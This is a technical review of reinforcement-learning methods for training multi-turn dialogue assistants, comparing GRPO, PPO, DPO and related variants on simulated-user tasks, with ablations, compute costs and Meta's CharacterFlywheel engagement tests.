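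The study mainly tested whether training with masked customers helps an assistant serve them. In the most favourable comparison, it raised success by 5.7 points, more than two standard errors. Those standard errors account for the choice of tasks and the simulator's randomness but not for differences between training runs, and the gain is smaller than the 6.1-point gap between identical runs. Most of the other gains were about 3 points or less. Masking had a clearer harmful effect on assistants trained with complete messages, lowering their success on the booking tasks by about 11 points.

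*T²PO* repeated its runs with three random seeds for the environment. On WebShop, GRPO's success rate was 68.6 ± 4.1% with the 4-billion-parameter model and 69.5 ± 8.0% with an 8-billion-parameter one. When a sampling technique was added to another group-based method on the smaller model, the average barely changed, from 73.8% to 74.0%, but the spread rose from 3.0 to 8.2. This increase may be due to chance. If two methods are equally variable and their results are normally distributed, spreads estimated from three runs of each will differ by at least this factor about a quarter of the time.

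The same problem affects the claim that offline training is more consistent. In the tutoring and editing experiments described earlier, offline DPO varied less between runs than interactive GRPO with a prompted simulator. This fits DPO's reputation, but differences of that size are common with only three runs. With a calibrated simulator, GRPO varied less than DPO in mathematics.

### DPO has its own failures

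DPO can fail even as its loss improves, because the probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies can both fall, as in the earlier tutoring example. Deng and colleagues took the idea of likelihood displacement partly from earlier work on DPO, including *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) by Razin, Malladi and colleagues.

Suppose a booking assistant can book at once, ask one question or ask two, and that training can change only its general tendency to ask questions. With $k$ for the number of questions, the trained policy is

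$$\pi_\theta(k)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(k)\,e^{\theta k}$$

Raters compare only the first two replies, and 75% of them prefer one question. In this model, the log-probability of the preferred reply changes with $\theta$ at the rate

$$\frac{d\log\pi_\theta(1)}{d\theta}=\pi_\theta(0)-\pi_\theta(2)$$

If the assistant is already more likely to ask two questions than none, training it to ask one question makes it less likely to ask one. The DPO loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta\theta)=0.75$, or $\theta=(\log 3)/\beta$.

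| Reply | Before training | DPO optimum, $\beta=0.5$ | DPO optimum, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books at once (rejected) | 20% | 0.5% | almost 0% |
| Asks one question (preferred) | 30% | 6.2% | 0.001% |
| Asks two questions (never rated) | 50% | 93.3% | over 99.99% |

This is also a simple case of over-optimisation, in which improving the training objective further makes the model worse for its users. The preference data contain no evidence that customers want two questions, but the loss falls as the two-question reply becomes dominant. An online method would sample that reply and could learn from the reward that customers dislike it. A real model has far more than one adjustable tendency, so it could learn to distinguish one question from two, but nothing in the data requires it to.

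The example also shows why DPO is sensitive to $\beta$. At the optimum, the odds of the preferred reply over the rejected one have grown by a factor of $3^{1/\beta}$, which is 9 for $\beta=0.5$ and 59,049 for $\beta=0.1$. With the same raters, the settings in the REFUEL experiments would give factors from about 39 (for $\beta=0.3$) to $8\times10^{15}$ (for $\beta=0.03$). Training normally stops long before it reaches the optimum, so the learning rate and the number of passes over the data also matter. A comparison that changes $\beta$ but keeps the same stopping point therefore tests the combined effect of these settings.

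The collapse in the SDPO experiments shows that real dialogue training can fail severely. The researchers changed the segment lengths deliberately, so the result is evidence that segment length caused the collapse. A developer can watch for such failures by plotting the probabilities of preferred and rejected replies separately and by sampling new conversations during training, even if the model is never trained on them.

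## Ablation experiments: which stabilising measures help

An ablation experiment compares versions of a method trained with and without one of its parts, with everything else kept the same. Researchers mostly run these experiments on methods they invented, and they may have tuned outside baselines only lightly. The drop in performance when they remove one part is therefore stronger evidence than the full method's lead over an outside baseline. Even that drop can be misleading if they trained each version only once.

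### Separate credit for each turn

GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same advantage. In *Turn-PPO*, Li and colleagues use a critic to give each turn its own. Each reply counts as one action, and the critic predicts the final reward once per turn, after reading the latest message from outside the model. The reply's advantage comes from the changes between these predictions. Token-level PPO makes a prediction after every token, so the text grows by one token between predictions within a reply but by a whole message between replies. Li and colleagues argue that mixing these two kinds of step makes the critic less accurate.

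| Task and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3 1.7B, no written reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3 1.7B, written reasoning | crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5 3B | crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5 7B | crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

*Average rewards from Li and colleagues. Neither task involves dialogue.*

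Most of the added stability came with the switch from GRPO to PPO. Going from token-level PPO to Turn-PPO added little on WebShop and more on Sokoban. Turn-PPO moves the critic from tokens to turns, and it also clips whole replies, using the product of their token ratios. If each token in a 200-token reply becomes 0.1% more probable, the product is 1.22, which exceeds the usual limit of 1.2. On Sokoban, Turn-PPO clipped far more often than token-level PPO, so some of its gain there may come from more cautious updates. Task coverage also complicates the comparison with GRPO on WebShop, where each batch of 256 rollouts covered 16 tasks under GRPO and 256 under PPO.

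In dialogue, unlike in shopping and puzzle tasks, the user's next message can be used to assign credit. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* describes a simulated customer that produces a label with each message, hidden from the assistant. Confirming, closing the conversation or supplying a requested detail scores +1, a vague answer scores 0, and asking for clarification, objecting or changing one's mind scores −1. The algorithm standardises these scores across rollouts at the same turn number and adds half the result to the GRPO advantage of the preceding turn.

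Over three runs per method, this raised average success on nine sets of customer-service tasks from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model, and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Most of the gain came from two sets of telecom support tasks, on which the larger model improved from 26.3% to 83.6% and from 50.6% to 82.7%. On the other seven sets, the average gain was 2.7 points for the smaller model and only 0.4 for the larger. Telecom customers change settings on their own phones and report what happened, so their next message is unusually good evidence about the advice they just received.

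A further test with the smaller model, using one run per condition, shows that the labels help only when they are accurate and attached to the right turn. Success was 39.4% with the proper labels, 34.7% with no labels, 33.9% when each label went to the wrong turn, 32.7% when the signs were random and 15.1% when they were reversed. With real customers, a developer would have to infer the labels from what people write.

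### Grouping turns by a written summary

Bao and colleagues estimate turn-level credit without a critic or reaction labels. Their method, STAGPO (state-grouped policy optimisation), compares turns from different rollouts that have reached the same situation. Customers phrase things freely, so two conversations almost never have identical histories. Before each action, the assistant therefore writes a structured summary, hidden from the customer, that records what the task requires, which details are missing and how the last three tool calls turned out.

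A program reduces this summary to a key, which contains the kind of booking, the pending action, the list of known details and the result of the latest tool call. The key records that a date is known but not which date, so a conversation about 14 March can match one about 20 March. Turns with the same key form a group if they come from at least three of the eight rollouts. For turn $t$ of rollout $i$, which has $T_i$ turns and reward $R_i$, the advantage becomes

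$$\hat A_{i,t} = \hat A_i + \frac{\gamma^{T_i-t}R_i - \bar G}{\sigma}$$

Here $\hat A_i$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of rewards on the task, and $\gamma = 0.95$ reduces the credit for slow successes. $\bar G$ is the average of $\gamma^{T_i-t}R_i$ over the group.

Suppose four of eight attempts at the Seattle booking succeed. GRPO then gives each success an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. Three of the eight attempts reach a point where the route is known, the date is missing and a search has just returned some flights.

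| Attempt | What the assistant does | Turns left | Reward | GRPO advantage | Added by grouping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Asks for the date | 2 | 1 | +1 | +0.71 | +1.71 |
| B | Asks for the date | 6 | 1 | +1 | +0.38 | +1.38 |
| C | Books without asking | 4 | 0 | −1 | −1.09 | −2.09 |

The discounted rewards are 0.90, 0.74 and 0, and their average is 0.55. Grouping more than doubles the penalty for the premature booking, but it can still penalise a good turn. If the assistant in attempt C had asked for the date and later confused the airports, its question would also have received −2.09. Asking scores higher only on average, over many rollouts.

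Bao and colleagues separated the effect of grouping from the effect of writing the summary. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model in three ways, three times each, always after the same cold start and with masked customers.

| Training | Success with masked customers | Success with complete messages |
|---|---|---|
| Summary and grouping (STAGPO) | 76.8 ± 1.0 | 84.1 ± 2.5 |
| Summary without grouping | 60.1 ± 3.6 | 69.0 ± 5.6 |
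| Neither | 62.5 ± 6.9 | 70.5 ± 3.8 |

*Success rates in per cent on restaurant, hotel, train and attraction bookings, with standard deviations over three runs.*

With masked customers, the worst run with grouping scored 75.7%, while the best run with neither part scored 69.6%. None of the grouped runs collapsed. This is some of the best evidence for any stabilising measure in dialogue. However, switching off the grouping also removed the discount for slow conversations, so part of the gain may come from rewarding speed, which matters here because conversations end after 16 turns.

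The benefit may also depend on rollouts producing matching summaries. In the booking tasks without a cold start, the share of grouped turns fell from 24% early in training to 19% at the end, and STAGPO scored 67.1%, compared with 72.0% for plain GRPO. After a cold start, the share rose from 30% to 48%. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated shop-service conversations, STAGPO scored 35.4% without a cold start, compared with 24.0% for GRPO, even though the share of grouped turns fell there too. Its reward on that test gave partial credit for failed conversations, which may have helped.

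For a 4-billion-parameter model, STAGPO scored 6.7 points higher than GRPO with masked customers in the study's main comparison, but only STAGPO had a cold start. When GRPO also had one, the lead shrank to 4.3 points. Among models trained and tested on complete messages, STAGPO led by 0.2 points. Each figure comes from a single run.

### Branching rollouts

Developers can also branch the conversation so that the replies they compare follow exactly the same history, as REFUEL does with two continuations. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (Peng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses more branches for open-ended chat. After each reply, a simulated user estimates its own probability of ending the conversation, and a lower probability gives the reply a higher immediate reward. A joke may get a high immediate reward but leave nothing to talk about afterwards.

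At each turn, the model writes eight replies. The algorithm continues the conversation after each one for a few turns, with two new replies at every step. Each reply's score is 30% its own reward and 70% the average reward at the ends of its branches. GRPO compares the eight scores, and the conversation resumes from one of the eight replies, chosen at random. With a limit of ten turns, the continuations last five turns at the start of the conversation, and there are none at the end. Branching eight ways at all ten turns would produce over a billion conversations.

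In the ablation, averaging over the branches lengthened conversations from 4.53 to 5.23 exchanges but raised the total reward only from 3.02 to 3.12. The reward per exchange therefore fell from about 0.67 to 0.60, meaning that the simulated user was closer to leaving. Five people who chatted with the finished models rated the branching model 2.77 out of 4 for engagement, compared with 2.72 for GRPO and 2.79 for the model before reinforcement learning. There is little sign, then, that branching made conversations more engaging. Each training step with branching took 39 seconds, compared with 24 for GRPO.

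### When rewards barely differ

Dialogue training often produces groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. In the customer-service experiments with reaction labels, these made up 39% of groups for the smaller model and 31% for the larger one. Developers can discard these groups, replace them with new ones or add rewards that distinguish between the attempts.

*RAGEN-2* also discards groups whose rewards differ only slightly. After each round of rollouts, it ranks tasks by the variance of their rewards and keeps the top ones until they account for 90% of the total variance. Suppose a batch has eight tasks with 16 attempts each, and the numbers of successes are 8, 8, 4, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The filter keeps the first four tasks and drops the rest. The model could learn nothing from the three tasks without any success, but the one success in 16 might have been the start of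 progress on a hard problem.

With PPO and a 3-billion-parameter model, filtering raised the best success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on Frozen Lake, but made almost no difference on two sets of mathematics tasks. With GRPO, the effects on the four tasks ranged from −3.0 to +9.0 points and averaged 2.4, though the paper gives the average as 3.7. All these figures are based on the highest scores reached during training, so they don't show whether filtering prevents a later collapse.

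In a second, more direct test of the mechanism, the researchers divided tasks into quarters by reward variance and trained a separate model on each quarter. Performance fell steadily from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest. However, training on more tasks with only one attempt at each is simpler than filtering and may help as much. On Sokoban, PPO scored 15.6% with 8 tasks and 16 attempts at each, and filtering raised this to 23.6%. Using 128 different tasks with one attempt at each also gave 23.6%, without filtering. GRPO can't use that arrangement because it needs several attempts at each task to compare.

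None of these tests involved dialogue, and the Frozen Lake results are a reason for some caution in applying the findings to it. Filtering helped when up to half of the moves were random, but its advantage disappeared when 80% or more were. When outcomes depend mostly on chance, a large spread in rewards no longer means that the model's choices mattered. Unpredictable customers could have the same effect in dialogue. Filtering did at least shorten training steps by 26% to 41%, because fewer rollouts entered the gradient.

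Denser rewards have a mixed record in booking dialogues. Bao and colleagues gave a bonus of 0.1 for attempts to repair a misunderstanding, such as asking for missing information. Only 6.6% of groups gained a signal from the bonus that the task reward didn't already give, and success on 100 new tasks didn't change. They also tried rewarding the assistant for accurate summaries. Within a group, accuracy had almost no correlation with success (between −0.07 and 0.04), and the extra reward reversed the sign of the advantage for 13% to 17% of rollouts. Average reward during training was 6.6 points lower than without the summary reward. These were exploratory single runs, but their contrast with the telecom results suggests that a denser reward can fill in a missing signal only if it is related to success.

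### KL penalties and clipping

These experiments provide little evidence that a KL penalty prevents collapse. Removing it did not stop GRPO's crashes on WebShop, as described earlier. *RAGEN-2* varied the weights of the KL penalty and of an entropy bonus. Changing either weight affected how varied the model's reasoning was for a given prompt, but hardly affected how much the reasoning depended on the prompt. In the booking experiments, STAGPO and GRPO used the same penalty weight, yet STAGPO's policy ended only about a quarter as far from the reference model. Better credit assignment may have reduced drift more than the penalty did.

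Some evidence from dialogue supports whole-reply clipping. GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation) replaces GRPO's separate token ratios with their geometric mean over a reply. For the 200-token reply in the example, this gives 1.001 instead of 1.22, so length alone doesn't trigger the limit. Peng and colleagues trained three models with both methods and tested them on three sets of chats. GSPO produced longer conversations in all nine comparisons, by 0.07 to 0.37 exchanges. Both methods served only as baselines, so the researchers had little reason to favour either. However, conversation length is a poor measure of quality and does not measure collapse.

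These studies don't test other clipping choices. Bao and colleagues, for example, set the upper limit at 0.28 and the lower at 0.2 in every run of their main STAGPO study, so their results can't show whether using unequal limits helped.

### Stale rollouts and reverse-turn updates

Refreshing the data often is the simplest way to limit drift between the policy and its rollouts, as the semi-online DPO experiments showed for single questions. In *RTPO* (reverse-turn policy optimisation), Li and colleagues refresh it within each conversation:

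1. The current policy completes a whole conversation, and a program saves the state at the start of every turn.
2. Training begins with the last turn. The policy writes several new replies from the saved state, and the algorithm compares each one's reward with their average.
3. The optimiser updates the model using only the tokens of those replies.
4. The updated policy returns to the turn before, writes new replies there and continues each one to the end. The process repeats until it reaches the first turn.

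By the time training reaches the first turn, the continuations come from a policy already trained on the later turns. Because these continuations are freshly sampled, the algorithm avoids the long products of probability ratios that make exact corrections noisy. Applying the method to dialogue would require resetting the user to an earlier point in the conversation, which is possible with a simulator but not with a person.

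Li and colleagues tested how much fresh continuations help by comparing RTPO with a version that reused the original continuations and corrected for their age with a capped importance weight. The tasks were question-answering with web search.

| Test | Questions | Correct with reused continuations | Correct with fresh continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 103 | 24 | 30 |
| XBench | 100 | 8 | 15 |
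| WebWalkerQA | 200 | 12 | 19 |
| HLE | 2,096 | 261 | 254 |

Fresh continuations did better on three tests and slightly worse on the largest, HLE. This pattern is plausible, because Li and colleagues describe HLE as needing shorter searches. But no single difference reaches two standard errors if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, which is weak evidence for a method that generates so many more turns. With ten turns and eight attempts, GRPO generates 80 turns per task. RTPO generates ten for the original conversation and then seven continuations from every turn, for a total of 395 turns if every continuation runs to the tenth turn.

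RTPO reached 61.7% accuracy and GRPO 53.7%, a gap of 8.0 points. The headline 21.5% improvement over GRPO that Li and colleagues report is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over the untrained model.

Part of that gap may arise because, in the main experiments, the model wrote its replies from a shortened history but the baselines computed probabilities from the full history during training, which distorts their ratios. When Li and colleagues gave all methods the full history throughout, RTPO led the best rival by only about one point on four mathematics tests. RTPO's own accuracy on one of them, AIME25, rose from 26.7% to 70.0%. RTPO already sampled and trained on matching histories, so the missing information seems to have mattered far more here than the order of the updates.

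### Malformed and unproductive turns

Some rollouts contain empty replies or invalid tool calls. A filter can discard these conversations before the update so that a few improbable tokens don't dominate it. This also removes the penalty for writing such turns, so developers often add a separate penalty for breaking the format.

In *T²PO*, Wang and colleagues tested such a filter on WebShop. It reached 76.2% success, compared with 73.8% for GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares turns starting from identical states. GiGPO's results varied by about 3 points between runs, so the difference could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues were comparing the filter with their own method, so they may not have spent much time tuning it.

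The method targets valid but unproductive text. It scores the model's uncertainty at each token, using the entropy and how strongly probability is concentrated on the most likely tokens. If the score stops changing noticeably during reasoning, the method ends the reasoning and makes the model act. If a turn's average score is almost the same as the previous turn's, it discards the turn and samples another, up to a fixed number of times.

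| Version | Success on WebShop |
|---|---|
| T²PO | 81.6% |
| Without ending the reasoning early | 73.3% |
| Without resampling turns | 63.7% |
| Fixed limit on reasoning length instead | 79.2% |
| GiGPO, with neither measure | 73.8% |

The ablation suggests that both measures are important, but resampling alone did no better than GiGPO, and ending the reasoning early without resampling did 10 points worse than GiGPO. The two measures may work only in combination, or the ablation runs may have differed by chance. A fixed limit on reasoning length, which takes one line to set up, came within 2.4 points of the full method. Simply replacing uninformative groups of rollouts, as some versions of GRPO do, made almost no difference to GiGPO.

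### Conflicting evidence on the cold start

A cold start, or fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, should help if the model's initial behaviour prevents it from earning any reward. On WebShop, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own successful attempts. Without this step, T²PO's success rate fell from 81.6% to 61.3%, the largest drop in their ablation.

In booking dialogues, the effect depended on the model, the algorithm and the users.

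| Model and method | Customers in training and testing | No cold start | Cold start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, GRPO | Complete messages | 74.9 | 75.8 |
| 2B, GRPO | 40% masked | 72.0 | 62.5 |
| 2B, STAGPO | 40% masked | 67.1 | 76.8 |
| 4B, GRPO | Complete messages | 85.5 | 87.9 |
| 4B, GRPO | 20% masked | 82.4 | 87.0 |
| 4B, GRPO | 40% masked | 74.8 | 77.2 |

*Success rates in per cent from Bao and colleagues. "2B" and "4B" are billions of parameters.*

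The same preparation appears to harm GRPO with the smaller model and help it with the larger. The 9.5-point drop is the difference between two three-run averages, but the runs varied so much that it is only about twice its standard error. The gains for the larger model come from single runs, and two of the three are well within the 6.1-point difference between runs of the smaller model with the same setup. Chance is a less convincing explanation because all three results improved, but it can't be ruled out.

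Bao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on only 33 conversations narrowed what the small model tried, and that GRPO then reinforced the model's repeated tool calls because it gives every turn the same credit. This would explain why STAGPO benefited from the same cold start, but it is untested because they didn't vary the number or choice of conversations. On τ²-bench, a cold start raised the small model's GRPO score from 24.0% to 39.6% even with heavily masked customers, so no general rule about small models fits all these results.

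### Changing the simulated user

When the simulator learns alongside the assistant, the two can adapt to each other and drift into conversations that wouldn't suit any real customer. Many developers therefore freeze the simulator, which is a reasonable precaution. The customer-service experiments with reaction labels and the open-ended chat experiments both used frozen simulators, but neither study included a learning simulator for comparison, so they don't measure the effect of freezing.

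Peng and colleagues made a frozen user simulator stricter during training by multiplying its probability of leaving by a factor that rose from 1.0 to 1.2 over 100 steps. The simulated user left when the multiplied probability reached 50%, so by the end an original probability of about 42% was enough. In the ablation, adding this schedule lengthened conversations from 4.12 to 4.47 exchanges. Because the tolerance changes during training, a falling reward curve in these runs may reflect a stricter user rather than a worse assistant.

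Training the simulator on real conversations addresses a different problem, its lack of realism. After Peng and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on chats between players and characters in an online game, the correlation between the lengths of its conversations and those of real users rose from −0.46 to 0.74. They also added examples of a particular user's earlier chats to the simulator's prompt, which lengthened the trained assistant's conversations from 3.90 to 4.12 exchanges, a small gain on an indirect measure. The earlier calibration experiment gives stronger evidence that the choice of simulator matters, although its simulator imitated another language model.

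Bao and colleagues found no consistent benefit from exposing the assistant to a variety of difficult customers during training. With 40% masking in the test, their 4-billion-parameter model scored 74.6% after GRPO training on complete messages, 77.8% after training on a mixture of masking levels and 75.4% when masking increased gradually. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the figures were 63.7%, 52.0% and 62.9%. Changing the simulator's size did not help consistently either. After four passes through the training tasks, assistants did better with the simulator they had trained with, but this pattern disappeared after eight passes.

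### The measures compared

| Measure | Problem | Evidence in dialogue | Evidence only from other tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-level critic | Shared credit | None | PPO avoided GRPO's crashes; a turn-level critic added modest gains | A second model and sensitive learning rates |
| Credit from the user's next message | Shared credit | Gains of 5.9 and 10.2 points over three runs, mostly in telecom tasks | – | Labels for the user's reactions |
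| Grouping turns by written summary | Shared credit | 76.8% against 60.1% over three runs; without a cold start, worse than GRPO on bookings but better on τ²-bench | – | Extra text every turn and a key designed for each domain |
| Branching rollouts | Short-sighted rewards | Longer conversations, but little change in human ratings | – | About 1.6 times the time per step |
| Filtering by reward spread | Missing signal | None | Higher peak scores in most settings; no advantage when outcomes were very random | None; steps took 26–41% less time |
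| Bonuses for repairs or accurate summaries | Missing signal | No improvement in single runs | – | Extra scoring and a risk of rewarding the wrong behaviour |
| KL penalty | Drift | Not tested separately | Removing it did not stop crashes | A reference model |
| One probability ratio per reply | Drift | Longer conversations in nine of nine comparisons | – | Almost none |
| Reverse-turn updates | Stale rollouts and shared credit | None | Fresh continuations did better on three of four search tests | Up to five times as many generated turns |
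| Removing malformed turns | Bad data | None | A 2.4-point gain, within the usual variation | Discarded rollouts |
| Ending or resampling unproductive turns | Wasted text | None | 81.6% against 73.8%; a fixed length limit reached 79.2% | Extra sampling |
| Cold start | Poor initial behaviour | Mixed | Removing it cost 20 points on WebShop | A short round of fine-tuning |
| Freezing the simulator | A drifting user | Used but not tested | – | None |
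| Training the simulator on recorded users | An unrealistic user | Large gain in one editing test, where it imitated the test user | – | Conversation data and fine-tuning |

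## Training costs, laboratory practice and tests with real users

A method that trains without collapsing can still need too much data or computing time to be practical. Researchers call a method *sample-efficient* if it learns a lot from little data, but they measure efficiency in different ways, and a method can do well on one measure and badly on another. The number of conversations matters most when people play the user, because their time is scarce. The number of tokens generated is a fairer measure when simulated conversations differ in length. In Wang and colleagues' editing experiment, for example, training with the prompted simulator lengthened conversations from about 2,500 tokens to 4,000, an increase of about 60%. Accelerator hours, the number of GPUs multiplied by the time they run, also include the computation used by the simulator and the judge.

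### One GRPO prompt and one DPO pair

Wang and colleagues sampled 32 conversations of up to seven rounds for each prompt. Each round takes one message from the simulator and one reply from the model, so a single prompt can require 224 simulator calls and 224 replies. For mathematics, a judge model also scored each finished conversation, which brings the total to as many as 480 calls. Each conversation contributed to a single update.

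A DPO pair consists of two replies to the same history. Once the replies are generated and ranked, training can make any number of passes over the data without generating more. Static-history GRPO falls in between, since it generates new replies but never calls a simulator.

However, ranking the replies can itself take many model calls. CollabLLM ranked the replies in its pairs by simulating how the conversation continued after each one. If each reply gets three continuations of two rounds, that adds 12 calls per reply, so a pair takes 26 calls, including the two that generate the replies. One interactive GRPO prompt would still take as many calls as 17 such pairs, excluding calls to the judges.

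Generation is also slow, and extra hardware can't fully fix this, because a model has to write its tokens one after another. A training pass over existing text processes all the tokens in parallel. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) identifies sequential generation as the main bottleneck that GRPO shares with PPO. GRPO saves memory and computation by dropping the critic, but this doesn't remove the bottleneck, which DPO doesn't have. Conversations make the problem worse because the simulator can't answer until the assistant has finished writing.

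### What published runs cost

Two of the 2026 dialogue studies report enough detail to compare the number of conversations with GPU-hours. Wang and colleagues give figures for tutoring and editing, and *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* gives them for open-ended chat.

| Training | Conversations per step | Steps | Conversations in total | GPU-hours |
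|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics tutoring | 8,192 | 10 | about 82,000 | 128–256 |
| Document editing | 8,192 | 20 | about 164,000 | 128–256 |
| Open-ended chat | 320 | about 300 | about 96,000 | about 600 |

The chat run used slightly more conversations than the mathematics run but at least twice as many GPU-hours. It ran for three days on eight GPUs. Two trained the assistant, two ran the simulator, and four ran the two judge models. Including preliminary work and restarts, the 16 training runs in that study took about 11,000 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning the main simulator took another 120 GPU-hours, but the researchers had to do that only once.

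Wang and colleagues don't report the compute used for the offline DPO baseline, for the 235-billion-parameter judge, or for generating the nearly 18,000 conversations used to calibrate the simulators, so their results don't show how much accuracy each method gains per GPU-hour. They acknowledge that interactive training needs much more computation than training on recorded histories, which they say needs only a single forward and backward pass over fixed data. That description is roughly true of one pass of DPO, but not of their own static-history GRPO, which has to generate new replies.

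Developers can partly control the cost of training by choosing the batch size. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* trained its 8-billion-parameter model on batches of 128 conversations, a sixty-fourth of the number used by Wang and colleagues. If the conversations were equally noisy, the random error in each gradient would be eight times as large, but the developer could make 64 updates with the number of conversations that Wang and colleagues used for one.

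Training can also require fewer conversations if the agent learns more from each one. Phan and colleagues turn the private thoughts and reactions generated by their simulator into coaching notes on individual replies. They use the notes to supervise the agent's training, but the agent sees only the public conversation when it talks with the simulator. Real customers don't supply their private thoughts, so this technique depends on a simulator that generates realistic ones.

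### ArCHer and the reuse of old conversations

PPO and GRPO normally discard conversations after a few updates at most. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, kept every past interaction and used it to train a critic. In the notation used earlier, the critic learns two predictions:

$$Q(s_h,y_h) \approx r_h + \gamma V(s_{h+1}), \qquad V(s_h) \approx \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_h)}\left[Q(s_h,y)\right]$$

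Here $r_h$ is the reward at turn $h$. The first prediction uses a stored turn, including the user's actual answer. For the second, the current policy writes new replies to the stored history and the critic scores them, so no user has to respond. The policy learns from the difference $Q-V$. If an earlier version of a booking assistant asked for the date and the customer said "14 March", the critic can keep using that exchange to estimate the question's value long after the policy has changed.

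In Twenty Questions, a game in which the model identifies a hidden word by asking yes-or-no questions, ArCHer reached an average score of −17 with fewer than 1,000 samples. PPO needed more than 100,000, and it improved steadily only with at least 1,024 rollouts per gradient step. Zhou and colleagues suggest that high gradient variance was the reason.

This hundredfold gain is striking, but a score of −17 is not far above the minimum of −20, as each wrong turn loses one point. In a separate offline test, imitating the recorded games scored −16.8. The hundredfold figure also counts interactions rather than computation, and ArCHer uses extra computation to train its critics and write new replies. The policy was GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and another small model answered the questions. The result is good historical evidence that reusing data can reduce the number of conversations needed,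 but it doesn't show how large the reduction would be for a modern assistant.

Reusing old data also made training more stable. In a similar game about cities, training was unstable when the critic learned from only the latest 48 rollouts, and steadier when it had more. But when the researchers trained ArCHer entirely offline with an ordinary policy gradient, it scored −20, the worst possible result. A variant that kept the policy close to the recorded replies scored −14.1. Without new conversations to correct it, a critic can overestimate the value of replies that aren't in the data, and the policy will learn to produce them.

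SWEET-RL, by the same first author, appeared a year later and relied on recorded conversations. Zhou and colleagues say they did this because online interaction with people may be costly. They also argue that critics like ArCHer's generalise poorly when there is little fine-tuning data.

### Why Meta chose DPO for Llama 3

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta tried PPO but chose DPO because it needed less computation for large models and gave better results, especially at following instructions. The company does not list PPO's instability among its reasons, so citing instability as a motive would be an inference.

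Meta's DPO training was only partly offline. It ran in several rounds and mainly used the newest preference data, which came from the best models of the previous round. The recorded replies therefore resembled what the current model would write, as in iterative DPO. DPO also needed stabilising, so Meta removed formatting tokens, such as those that mark the end of a message, from the loss for both the preferred and the rejected replies. When the loss included these tokens, the model could repeat itself at the end of a reply or stop abruptly.

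### Training a social chatbot on live traffic

By 2026, Meta was describing a different mixture of methods. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, report on 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The company released eight of them after the product's public launch in July 2024. Each cycle worked roughly as follows:

1. The current model talked with the public and with internal testers, and a program selected a varied sample of these conversations.
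2. Annotators compared replies, either to recorded histories or in live chats of their own, and Meta trained reward models on their preferences.
3. Developers fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on good replies and applied DPO to a small set of preferences.
4. Online reinforcement learning improved the model further.
5. Some users received the new version, and Meta compared their behaviour with that of users who still had the old one.

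DPO had become a "small patch" for urgent problems of safety and style. For the online stage, Meta began with online DPO and later switched to a version of GRPO because it improved engagement in user tests. Nie and colleagues add that several other design choices can matter more than the loss. This fits the earlier single-question experiments, where the source of the replies mattered more than the choice between DPO and GRPO.

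Although the model served real users, during reinforcement learning it wrote only the final reply to a recorded history, as in static-history GRPO. Nie and colleagues say they did this to avoid the complexity of simulating full conversations. They concede that it makes the training less on-policy, and try to compensate by using histories from recent versions of the model and retraining often. The compute needed to generate long conversations with a 70-billion-parameter model may also have influenced the decision, but they don't say so.

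Meta trained models to predict live users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or whether the user would write again within ten minutes, but found these signals noisy even after extensive filtering. It used only those two predictions, and only to select examples for supervised fine-tuning, while annotators' preferences guided the reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues call the effective use of user signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

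To test a new version, Meta typically gave it to a random 10% of users for a week and compared them with another 10%. *Engagement breadth* is the average share of evaluation periods in which a user was active, and *engagement depth* is the average amount of activity among active users. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch improved on both measures, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Depth alone can mislead because it can rise when less active users leave. If one person sends ten messages and another sends two, the average is six, but it rises to ten if the second person stops using the chatbot. Neither measure shows whether the conversations were good for users.

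Version 12 was the exception, as its breadth rose by 0.05% but its depth fell by 2.9%. Before release, the reward model had scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, a win rate well above the usual 50–65%. On internal conversations, the win rate was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had overfitted the reward model. Unlike a training collapse, this failure would appear as an improvement on a plot of the reward. Meta responded by keeping the win rate below 65%, and engagement improved again in the next three versions. This is a strong reason to watch both win rates, but a single failure can't establish that 65% is the right limit.

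These tests are unusually good evidence about real users because Meta assigned people to versions at random. They show that a company could run this process on a large product, and that it usually increased engagement. But each version differed from the last in its data, reward models and fine-tuning as well as its reinforcement learning, so the tests don't show how much of the increase came from online training, or how well DPO alone would have done with the same data. Both accounts also come from one company, so they provide little evidence about what other laboratories do.

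### Do gains with a simulator carry over to people?

Most developers have no live product to learn from. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* reports paying participants $10 for a session of about 40 minutes. At that rate, replacing the roughly 100,000 simulated conversations in one training run with real ones would cost about $1 million. The 600 GPU-hours would cost $1,200 at an assumed $2 an hour. The saving is worthwhile only if what the assistant learns from a simulator also helps it with people.

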